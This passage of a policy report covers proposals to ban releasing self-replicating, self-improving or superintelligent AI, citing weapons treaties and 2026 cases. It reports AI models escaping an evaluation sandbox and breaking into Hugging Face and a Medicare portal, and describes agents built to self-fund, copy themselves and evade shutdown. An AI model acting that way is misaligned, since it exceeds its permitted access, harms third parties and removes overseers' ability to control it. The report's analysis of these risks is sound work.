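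The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people and prepared smallpox for use as a weapon. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and the United States suspected the truth but could not prove it because the convention has no inspectors. The Russian government did not admit the truth until 1992.

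Military advantage does not always defeat a ban. The United States gave up biological weapons, which can replicate themselves, largely because they were hard to control. But the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning them and secretly built more. A government that wants a ban may still be unable to tell whether its rival is obeying it.

Cheating on limits to autonomy would be even easier, because autonomy can be a setting in a drone's software. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones programmed to attack without a link to an operator. The manufacturer replied that the drone attacks only when an operator presses a button. An inspector who examined the wreckage might not be able to tell whether an operator had ordered a given attack.

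### Do commanders reject weapons they can't predict?

Commanders have a motive to restrict autonomous weapons, because a weapon that behaves unexpectedly may kill their own soldiers. Current practice fits this motive. According to the ICRC's 2025 paper, armies generally use autonomous weapons only against military objects such as missiles, radars and warships. Most operate only where civilians are absent or kept out by barriers, and a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time.

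But the ICRC notes that armies have used mines far less carefully. A soldier who lays a mine can't predict who will step on it in ten years, and by then the consequences usually fall on others. Commanders seem to mind unpredictability mainly when it harms their own side.

Governments sometimes keep using weapons that have harmed their own side. At Loos in 1915, the wind blew British chlorine gas back over British trenches, but the army went on using gas for the rest of the war. In Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries mistook a British and an American aircraft for missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen, but the US Army kept the Patriot.

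Commanders may also have less choice than they did about whether to use autonomous weapons. Jamming can cut the link between a drone and its operator, which makes drones that can finish an attack alone more useful. The ICRC sees armies moving towards swarms, offensive drones and a wider range of targets, all of which make supervision harder.

### Weapons that would evolve in the field

The UN draft, the ICRC's proposals and the Pentagon's directive don't mention weapons that copy themselves or evolve, but they would rule out most of them. If a population of armed drones produced altered copies without human selection, no commander could anticipate what the tenth generation would attack. Using that generation would violate the draft's flat prohibition, and the American rules would require new tests for each variant. The UN group's provisional agreement on that prohibition is the best evidence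 here for the political reading of the prediction, although governments can agree easily when none of them has such a weapon to give up.

A breeder scenario would be legal under all three sets of rules. An army could collect its drones' recordings every evening, train several new versions, test them and send the best one out in the morning. Drone makers in Ukraine and Russia already revise their software quickly to get around each other's jamming. Each side has a reason to shorten the human review of new versions, and an army that shortened it to a few seconds would have something close to an ecosystem scenario without deciding to build one.

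The draft has a larger gap for software. It covers systems that identify, select and engage targets, so a military program that copied itself between enemy computers to spy would probably fall outside it. Governments have already tolerated a similar program, the Stuxnet worm, which sabotaged Iranian centrifuges.

States could also keep weapons that fail the legal tests, in "the minimum quantity necessary" for training and for developing countermeasures. This exception makes sense for mines, because the few thousand that an army might keep for practice would have little effect in a war. It would not limit a self-copying program in the same way, because one copy is enough to make a million.

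Governments have tried before to ban weapons that nobody can call back. A 1907 convention prohibited unanchored sea mines unless they became harmless within an hour of leaving their operators' control, and it required anchored mines to become harmless as soon as they broke loose. Drifting mines still washed ashore in neutral countries throughout the First World War. The UN draft applies the same idea to autonomous weapons by requiring deactivation or self-destruction. That requirement would work better for a drone, whose battery soon runs out anyway, than for a program that can move to another computer.

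## AI agents loose on the internet in 2026

In 2026, AI agents that no government had approved were acting on the open internet. Programmers released some of them on purpose, and OpenAI lost control of two models. These cases show how governments respond to AI that at least resembles what the ban would forbid. Some of that resemblance comes from advertising, however, so what the agents actually did matters.

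### Automaton

On 18 February 2026 Sigil Wen, the founder of a start-up called Conway Research, released a free program that anyone may copy and change. The project page, Conway Research's *Automaton*, calls it a "self-improving, self-replicating, sovereign AI agent" that needs no human operator. It describes three abilities:

1. *Paying for its computing.* A person starts the program and gives it a name and a first instruction. The program creates its own cryptocurrency wallet, from which it pays for server time and access to a language model. As its balance falls it switches to a cheaper model, and at zero it stops.
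2. *Changing itself.* While it runs, the agent can edit its own source code, install tools and write new skills. It logs every change. The software blocks edits to a few protected files, including three rules of conduct that begin with "Never harm".
3. *Making copies.* An agent with enough money can rent another server, put funds in a new wallet, write a first instruction for the copy and start it.

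According to the page, selection pressure also decides which lineages survive. If all this worked as advertised, Automaton would be an ecosystem scenario in an open environment, where agents would die out when they went bankrupt.

The copies still depend on services that other parties control. A child agent gets the program and some money, but it and its parent both rent the language model that does their reasoning. OKX's *Conway's "Autonomous AI" Experiment*, an explainer on a cryptocurrency exchange's website, notes that the program is free but the servers, payment system and access to models are closed services that Conway runs. Conway could therefore stop any agent that relies on them, and the companies that make the models could cut off Conway. A skilled user might get around both by connecting the program to other servers and an open-weight model.

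Wen was also paying many of the bills. In an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), he said that thousands of agents were running, that they used up each $1,000 of server credits he bought within minutes, and that he had maxed out his personal credit cards. He was vague about which agents made money, on the grounds that traders don't advertise profitable strategies. That may be true, but it means nobody can check the most important claim, that some agents make money.

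Automaton's popularity is easier to document than its survival. Nancy (2026), in *Criticized by Vitalik Buterin for veering off course*, reported that more than 18,000 agents registered within days, and that speculators briefly pushed the total value of a digital token named after the project above $11 million. Registration shows only that somebody started an agent, and the token's price is not evidence that the software works.

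The few accounts of what happened afterwards are discouraging. In *An AI Agent Spent $39 and Earned $0. The Engineering Was Real*, the programmer vmxd describes admiring the code of a project with Automaton's slogan, then finding a user's report of a 14-day run. The agent had completed 276 goals, spent $39.26 on access to a model and earned nothing. Many of the goals were to write sales documents for customers who didn't exist, such as "Create live proposal batch #265".

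The best evidence of copying is *Surviving as an AI Agent*, an article posted by Tiphis and supposedly written by an agent on Conway's cloud. It says the agent started 371 child agents, all of which had stopped. Nobody has verified this, and the article ends by asking for tips. Even if it is accurate, the children were more like temporary workers than offspring, because their tasks lasted at most four hours.

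Agents built on other software haven't done much better. *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, on the blog samiopenlife, gives the accounts of an agent whose whole income came from one contract. In *We Went Looking for the Agentic Web*, Zinner and Beacon Bot (2026), a newsletter editor and the AI agent that helps run the newsletter, searched for agents with a continuing job, decisions that had consequences and a record that outsiders could inspect. They found only a handful. One manages a shop in San Francisco, but a company, Andon Labs, owns the business and can replace the model. Zinner and Beacon Bot admit that they probably missed agents inside companies, and a search like theirs would also miss an agent that was hiding.

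There is thus no good evidence that any Automaton lineage supported itself for long or evolved. This is not proof that none did.

### Did Automaton break any law?

Running Automaton probably broke no law. It rents its servers, so the computer misuse laws described earlier would apply only if an agent broke into a computer system. The EU's AI Act exempts most free and open-source systems unless they are for high-risk or prohibited uses or fall under its transparency rules.

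*Position*, a critique by the AI safety group COAI Research, argues that the AI Act assumes an accountable human provider or deployer, and that Automaton is deliberately designed without one. This is only partly right, because Wen was giving interviews under his own name and the program prompts whoever installs it for a creator's address. It would be harder to hold someone accountable for later generations, if a copy of a copy did damage years after the original owner had lost interest.

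No authority is known to have acted against Automaton. The loudest objection came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, the cryptocurrency network that Automaton's wallets use. On 19 February, according to the news site ForkLog, he warned against putting more distance between AI systems and human feedback. He said the project was producing "slop" for now and would increase the risk of an irreversible outcome once AI became powerful. Others in the cryptocurrency industry welcomed the experiment. Wei Dai, a research partner at the investment firm 1kx, said it was futile to tell others what not to build.

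A named person publicly released software that he advertised as self-replicating and evolving, and governments apparently let him, which counts somewhat against the political reading of the prediction. But COAI Research thought that current versions probably couldn't cause serious harm, and officials may have agreed or never heard of the project. Governments might still ban an agent that could earn money, even if they ignored this one because it couldn't.

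### OpenClaw

OpenClaw was far more widely used and came with more modest claims. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published it in November 2025 under another name. It runs on the user's own computer, takes instructions through ordinary messaging apps, and can read email, browse the web and run programs. It keeps notes between sessions and can write new skills for itself, so it changes with use. People install each copy, and the owner pays for it, so it doesn't need to earn money to keep running.

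Much of the alarm about OpenClaw concerned Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Posts there led to headlines about machines becoming conscious. But anyone with the right access key could post as any registered agent, and one person could control hundreds of them. Some of the most famous posts came from human marketing accounts, and others never appeared on the site.

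OpenClaw created real security problems because it gives a program access to a person's files and accounts, and strangers can influence that program through an email or a web page. The United Nations University found that OpenClaw had no sign-in system of its own. The university's computing centre built one and ran the agent inside hardened containers so that staff could use it.

In March 2026, Chinese authorities told government agencies and state-run enterprises, including large banks, not to run OpenClaw on office computers. Around the same time, a district of Shenzhen offered subsidies to companies that built on it. The restriction protected the state's own data and left the public free to use the agent. It was more like an employer's rule about unsafe software than a ban on release, and it is not evidence that China objected to an agent that changes itself.

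### The escape into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could find and exploit security flaws, and had relaxed some of their usual restrictions. The test environment's isolation failed, and the models searched for the answers to the test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

The case became public in stages:

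- *9–13 July:* A later reconstruction by Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the intruder's actions over roughly four and a half days, about two and a half of them inside the company's systems.
- *16 July:* The company announced the break-in and said that an autonomous AI agent system had carried it out from end to end. It didn't know whose.
- *21 July:* OpenAI said that its models were responsible, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026) reported. One was GPT-5.6 Sol and the other was unreleased.
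- *26 August:* OpenAI published its official report on the failures, according to Washenko (2026), in *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*.

Twelve days passed between the first recorded action and the public attribution, a delay that would matter to anyone enforcing a ban. During that time, Hugging Face could not determine which model was behind the attack, or whether it was a commercial service or an open-weight model, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*. *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* (Bailey, 2026) reports that many experts assumed a foreign government was probing the company's defences.

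The damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to some internal datasets and several credentials, and no evidence of tampering with public models. Replacing the credentials would not make any copied datasets secret again. The models that broke in also got into four accounts on four other services, according to The News International's *New details show how far the OpenAI hack went* (2026).

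OpenAI did not intend any of this. *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw "no malicious intent". An employee who typed the same commands could have gone to prison, but computer misuse laws fit this case badly because they mostly punish intent or recklessness.

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reports that the FBI declined to comment. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it had begun a review with outside advisers, overseen by its own safety committee. Delangue asked OpenAI for full disclosure and $100 million of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Legislators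 soon cited the incident in bills.

Bailey judged that the incident would not have triggered a report under the existing frontier AI laws of California, Illinois or New York. California's law, for example, treats a loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. Legislatures that want to learn of escapes before anyone is hurt would need to require reports of the escape itself.

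When Hugging Face investigated the attack, it first tried to use American commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack code. It then used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers. Sherman (2026) also drew attention to this in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*. The complete central control over AI reproduction that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want would forbid people to copy such a model freely, so it might have deprived Hugging Face of the tool it needed.

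Whether the incident was a release depends on how one reads "cannot reliably recall". No copy of either model's weights is known to have left OpenAI, so the company could presumably have switched both models off at any moment. But it would have had reason to do so only after learning that they had escaped, and as of late July it had not said when it first learned this.

### What an independent agent would still need

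Neither Automaton nor the escaped models could live on the internet without people. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, set out what such a system would take. They define a self-sovereign agent as one that keeps itself running by acquiring its own resources, without continuing human participation. They describe four levels:

1. The agent uses tools, but a human pays and can stop it by ending the process.
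2. It earns enough to cover its costs, but still depends on one host.
3. It copies itself to other hosts, so shutting down one copy doesn't end the lineage.
4. It also adapts its methods and code when conditions change.

An agent can reach the second level only if its expected revenue covers the cost of the model, tools, servers, payment fees and failed attempts. In the published accounts, agents earned far less than they spent. The agent that spent about $2,370 and earned $50 would have needed to earn roughly 47 times as much to break even.

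Qu and colleagues' third level requires that new copies appear faster than anyone takes old ones down. This doesn't account for copies that stop because they run out of money, which on present evidence is the most common reason copies stop. Meeting the condition also doesn't guarantee survival. Suppose each copy makes another 1.2 times a month on average and disappears at an average rate of once a month, all at random. A lineage that starts with one copy then has an 83% chance of dying out, because a few early losses can end it. If it starts with 20 copies, the chance is only about 3%.

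Qu and colleagues list four things that are missing:

- *Evidence of steady income.* Benchmarks show that agents can earn more than they cost on some tasks, but they mostly test one isolated task at a time.
- *Access to platforms.* Websites check identities and ban automated accounts. An agent that Andon Labs set to open a café in Stockholm ran into this problem, as Zinner and Beacon Bot describe. It could not get a Swedish digital ID, so a human had to log in for it where nothing else worked.
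- *Resistance to attack.* Strangers can plant instructions in the text an agent reads and trick it into giving away its money.
- *Reliable adaptation.* An agent that rewrites its strategy after a good week may make itself worse.

They nonetheless call such agents a "near-term possibility" and doubt that regulation can rule them out. Cloud companies and governments can make them rarer, but, in the paper's words, "centralized control affects prevalence, not existence". Some people will release an agent out of curiosity, ideology or malice, and the threat of a lawsuit won't stop anonymous releasers.

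Copying itself is probably not the hardest part for an AI agent. Some models have copied themselves to other computers in controlled tests, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a June survey, still judged that replicating onto outside infrastructure "remains out of reach".

 

Ordinary software can buy servers without a language model. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes file-sharing servers that rent more servers and pass on their economic settings, after a human starts the first one. The test ran the real code against replicas of the Bitcoin network and the server market, so it doesn't show that such a lineage would survive among real hosting providers and competitors.

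### Evolution in a simulated market

The clearest evidence of evolution comes from *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026), an experiment that released no agents onto the internet. It gave populations of 20 agents the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before each task.

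Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency. When one went bankrupt, the experimenters' program picked one of the five most profitable survivors, had the model rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation", and gave the result to a new agent. The researchers also ran a neutral version without money, in which the program replaced two agents at random each round, to show which changes came from the rewriting itself. They ran each version ten times.

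| Version | Payment rule | Correct answers, first and last round | Tokens per task, first and last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100 per answer, minus 500 if wrong | 37%, 94% | 312, 443 |
| Token | 100 per answer, minus 1 per token | 37%, 10% | 309, 160 |
| Neutral | None | 38%, 67% | 310, 383 |

The more working a model writes out, the more tokens (fragments of text) it uses. When tokens cost money, prompts such as "You are a silent calculator" took over. Agents that skipped the working were cheaper to run but usually wrong. In eight of the ten runs, all the surviving agents descended from a single founder.

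Nobody told the agents about the payments or gave them any feedback, so they could not have been scheming. The market priced only tokens, but accuracy collapsed along with token use because the two are linked in the model. This supports Müller and colleagues' worry that selection can produce traits nobody asked for. In the neutral version, rewriting alone tended to raise accuracy, although not significantly, which makes the result more convincing.

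The experiment paid for any answer, right or wrong, and a sceptic like Boudry could object that real customers would stop paying for a calculator that is wrong nine times in ten. But customers can't always check what they buy, and an agent that writes legal advice or summarises medical records might lose accuracy for a long time before anyone noticed. Pilgrim and colleagues tested only one model on one kind of task, so it is uncertain how often this would happen elsewhere.

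Automaton's design has the same basic loop, in which agents that can't pay disappear and profitable ones make altered copies. What it has lacked is enough profitable agents for selection to work on. Measured against the definitions used here, the four systems compare as follows:

| System | Self-improvement | Self-replication | Evolution | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automaton | It can rewrite its code, but nobody has shown that it gets better | Yes, by design, for the program but not the language model | None documented | Deliberate |
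| OpenClaw | Limited, through its notes and skills | No, people install it | At most a breeder scenario, as users choose which skills to share | Deliberate |
| OpenAI's models in July | None known | None known | None known | Accidental, for days |
| Simulated market | No, each agent stayed as it was | No, the experimenters' program made the copies | Yes | None |

The only system that clearly evolved never left the experiment, and the one that broke into another company is not known to have copied or improved itself. A law against releasing evolving AI would not have covered the July escape. It might have covered Automaton, but a prosecutor would have had to prove that the agents could evolve, with little evidence beyond the maker's advertising.

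## Bills and diplomacy to ban superintelligence and self-improving AI

In September 2026, two months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, lawmakers in London and Washington introduced bills to ban superintelligence. Neither bill has its government's support. Both go well beyond a ban on release because they would ban building such a system even in a sealed laboratory. A legislature could therefore reject them and still ban release.

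### The American bill

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and unveiled it on 23 September. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, Sanders is the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

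The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' press release for the bill, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cited recent AI escapes, noting that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged that their AI had hacked into other companies' systems. It also quoted promises by Anthropic in 2023, and by OpenAI and Meta in 2025, to pause or stop development if their technology outgrew their safeguards.

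Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a short summary, give two tests for superintelligence. A system is illegal if it meets either of them:

- It matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or somebody could easily modify it to do so.
- It is capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

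*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the first test more narrowly, as beating people in *most* domains or tasks. The difference could decide whether the bill bans a product already on sale. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model called Astra. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that roughly equals human reasoning. Such a model would match people across a broad range of tasks but might not beat them at most of those tasks.

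The second test is harder to apply because nobody can safely check whether a system can overthrow a government, so regulators would have to rely on weaker signs. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive humans, to help design weapons of mass destruction, or to modify their own functions. Stan reports that the bill's section-by-section summary lists self-modification as a warning sign to watch for, which sounds less strict than a ban. If Casar's description is right, the bill would ban a common kind of self-improvement and might cover an agent like OpenClaw, which writes new skills for itself. Sanders and Casar's own summary doesn't mention self-replication or evolution.

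The bill would also pause work on "advanced" AI, which according to Stan means any system trained with at least 10^25 operations. The EU presumes that general-purpose models above the same threshold pose systemic risk, and GPT-4 probably exceeded it in 2023. But the threshold measures only training computation, so the pause would not cover an agent that ran on a small model and kept rewriting its own instructions, however much it changed.

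This moratorium would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A permit system would then require companies to obtain a charter, submit their plans before development, and get final approval before public deployment. The length of the moratorium would depend heavily on the president's view of AI, since a president could prolong it by leaving posts vacant or shorten it by staffing the department quickly and approving lax rules.

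People who broke the law would face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", or forced dissolution. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, which assumes it could find every copy.

Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, although its sponsors can reintroduce it. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously, wanted "a more measured approach".

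Sanders had already tried an indirect approach in the U.S. Senate. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. The Senate referred it to a committee on 25 March.

Other members of Congress want much less. Common Dreams reports that Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a Stop Rogue AI Act, under which a federal agency would publish voluntary standards for deploying AI agents safely. Representative Brad Sherman worries that AI will become a "creature" with its own objectives and complains that there is almost no research on preventing this, according to his office's *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*. His focus on research resembles the approach Congress took in 2003, when it commissioned a study of self-replicating machines.

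### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the risk of extinction from superintelligence, drafted the bill. Sobel told Parliament that superintelligent AI would be "capable of improving itself, replicating itself and resisting attempts to shut it down", as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

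ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence by what it could do to the state, without comparing it to human intelligence. A system qualifies if it can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise, evade or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, an earlier amendment by Sobel used another definition, which covered systems that can autonomously compromise national security, "escape human oversight", and upend international stability.

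A definition based on harm has the advantage that it would not ban a brilliant but harmless chess program or chemist. Its weakness is that the clearest proof would come too late. The draft therefore also regulates three kinds of precursor:

- *Resources.* Designated suppliers of computing power would have to keep a register of who uses it, how much and for what purpose.
- *Skills.* The draft lists four: breaking into computers, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing weapons or other dangerous technology. A skill counts only if the system can exercise it without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take precautions against improving these skills.
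- *Accelerants.* These are research goals that would make superintelligence much more likely or feasible. The draft names one, automated AI research and development, and makes it a crime to pursue it.

The ban on automated research is the closest either bill comes to prohibiting self-improvement itself. It applies when an AI system largely determines the research's aims, designs or methods and no person has approved them before "each material stage".

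Under the draft, people who set up a laboratory's model to devise and run 200 experiments overnight, then use the best result to train its successor, could get life in prison. The same work might be legal if a researcher approved first the list of experiments and then the training plan. The draft does not define a "material stage," and a company in a hurry would be tempted to click through each approval without reviewing the work.

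The draft does not mention self-replication, despite Sobel's speech. The government could add it to the list of skills by regulation. In the meantime, the clause on acquiring money would probably cover an agent that earned enough to rent its own servers, which is what Automaton was supposed to do.

The two bills compare as follows:

| | American bill | British draft |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as superintelligence | AI that matches or beats people at a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity | AI that could defeat or evade the state's armed forces, government, spies or police |
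| Building it | Forbidden | Forbidden, including through recklessness |
| Releasing it | Forbidden | Forbidden if intentional |
| Self-improvement | A warning sign, or forbidden by Casar's account | Automated AI research is forbidden unless people approve each stage |
| Self-replication | Absent from the sponsors' summary | Not mentioned |
| Highest penalty | 20 years in prison; dissolution for companies | Life in prison; for companies, £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |

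The British draft deals with accidents better than most of the laws described so far. Its offence of deploying a superintelligence requires intent, so a laboratory that let one escape by mistake would not commit it. Prosecutors could still charge the laboratory with reckless development. The draft also calls for a self-reporting scheme, so that people who took the required precautions are not afraid to report an accident. On conviction, a court would have to order the model's weights and every copy destroyed, unless it needed some as evidence.

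The draft's main offences also apply to the Crown, including the armed forces and the intelligence services. The EU's AI Act, however, exempts military AI, and American computer-crime law exempts authorised intelligence work. The draft applies only where a substantial part of the work takes place in the United Kingdom, so British courts could not convict somebody under it for releasing a self-copying system from another country, even if the system spread to British computers.

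The bill is unlikely to pass. Pinsent Masons notes that private members' bills, which come from individual members rather than the government, very rarely become law. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) gives 13 November as the date of the bill's second reading, when MPs would first debate it in full. MPs apparently did not reach it. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) describes a debate due on 19 November as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber.

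### What companies are free to do

Sobel proposes life imprisonment for automated AI research, but companies are doing more and more of it and don't need a licence. In November 2026 METR, which evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research.

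Outsiders can't fully check this and have to trust METR's judgement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the evidence could help other developers accelerate too, which is a reasonable concern. METR had separately concluded that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated progress that applies whether the company has observed the speed-up or only expects it. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

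This is self-improvement in the sense used here, because the models help build their successors. People still decide which successors to train, so it is a breeder scenario. No law makes the threshold binding. Anthropic wrote it, decided when it was met, and can revise it.

Governments thus tolerate self-improvement inside companies, at least for now. This is consistent with the prediction that they will forbid *release*, since the self-improvement happens on computers the company controls. But it makes a general ban on self-improving AI look much less plausible than it would have been before the practice became valuable. By contrast, nobody was making money from releasing engineered organisms when the NIH banned their release in 1976.

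### Who wants a ban

The idea had broad support before either bill. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". *AI Data Center Moratorium*, the text of the March bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes the statement among its reasons.

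Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, signed the statement. So did Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, former Obama national security adviser Susan Rice, former Trump chief strategist Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry. Such a mixture is rare in American politics, but the signatories didn't have to agree on who would enforce the prohibition or how to measure consensus and buy-in.

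Polls show majorities for a ban, although the results depend on the question:

| Poll | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov for ControlAI, Britain, January 2025 | Banning AI that is smarter than humans | 60% in favour |
| Same poll | Banning AI that can make itself smarter or more powerful | 63% in favour |
| Same poll | Banning AI that can escape its environment | 75% in favour |
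| Gallup, US, spring 2025 | Keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or developing AI as fast as possible even with fewer rules | 80% for rules, 9% for speed |
| Future of Life Institute, US, autumn 2025 | When, if ever, anyone should develop superhuman AI | 64% said not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never; 5% said as quickly as possible |

The British poll is the most useful for this question because it had separate questions about three things that people often confuse. Respondents were noticeably more supportive of banning AI that can escape than of banning AI that is merely smarter than they are. This suggests a ban on release would be more popular than a ban on building superintelligence.

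Campaign groups commissioned the British poll and ran the autumn 2025 poll. Neither of the questions listed from these polls mentioned a downside. The 64% figure also combines people who want to wait with people who want to stop permanently. Gallup's question offered a trade-off, but "rules" could mean anything from a labelling requirement to a ban.

A majority in a poll may not change many votes, either. Cappelletti cites an AP-NORC survey from 2026 in which 53% of Americans were "extremely" or "very" concerned about AI's environmental impacts, up from 41% a year before. That concern could help Sanders even though it is unrelated to self-improving AI, because people who object to a data centre near their town may support a moratorium on building them. According to Axios, he and Bannon have allied on data centres.

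In Britain, more than 70 MPs and peers signed a letter in September asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back Sobel's bill. They came from Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party, among others, and included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. The range of parties is unusual, but the signatories make up only about one in twenty members of the two houses. Sobel says more than 125 parliamentarians support ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI, a looser commitment than a ban.

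Some of the bill's American supporters work for the companies it would restrict. Cappelletti reports that Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thinks the results could be superb or terrible and objects to taking that gamble. Speaking only for himself, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz thought the current course would most likely result in an existential catastrophe.

Some of their employers support more regulation. By September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI were calling for more government oversight than Trump wanted, though oversight falls short of a ban. Casar said that some people in the tech industry had objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. In 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman helped to launch Leading the Future, a campaign fund with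 more than $100 million, to resist strict rules.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, rejects the idea behind the ban. In an August 2026 essay quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*, he argued that the way to avoid the dangers of superintelligence is to "distribute it widely" and let everyone direct it. He assumes that people could still direct it after its release, which Sanders and Sobel doubt.

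### What governments have chosen instead

The Trump administration has mostly worked to remove AI rules. On his first day in office in January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI safety. In December 2025, he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In September 2026, he told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

Congress has been less consistent. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year limit on state AI laws from a budget bill. Nearly every Republican senator voted to let states keep regulating AI, though few of them want Congress to regulate it.

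The British government has moved towards regulation but not a ban. In December 2025 Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister, told Parliament that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously" and that the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, was gathering evidence (Narayan, 2025). A month later, a peer in the House of Lords urged the government to prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

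In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament on 7 September about incidents over the summer in which AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended. The AI Security Institute had reported one of them. He also cited the institute's finding that the length of hacking tasks the best models could reliably complete had been doubling every five months since late 2024, or growing about fivefold a year.

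The next day the government declined to support Sobel's bill. It did not consider a ban the "right approach" but was exploring narrower measures against threats to national security, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). By October Narayan was in the cabinet, but ministers still disagreed about how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026).

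In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to legislate "wherever necessary" and to make AI a central theme of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He said that the world was crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence". A minister who intended to ban superintelligence would be unlikely to describe it as nearly here.

A committee of MPs from three parties went further than the government but did not call for a ban. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found ten gaps in British policy. The government has no statutory power to demand access to a model or to halt its deployment, and companies have no duty to report incidents. Two of the gaps match distinctions made in this report: weak control over what companies do with models internally, and "insufficient safeguards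 for irreversible release". The committee noted that open-weight models are difficult to control once a developer has published them.

Australia had a more direct reason to act because an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, its public health insurance system, in June 2026. The government did not learn of the breach until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reported that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

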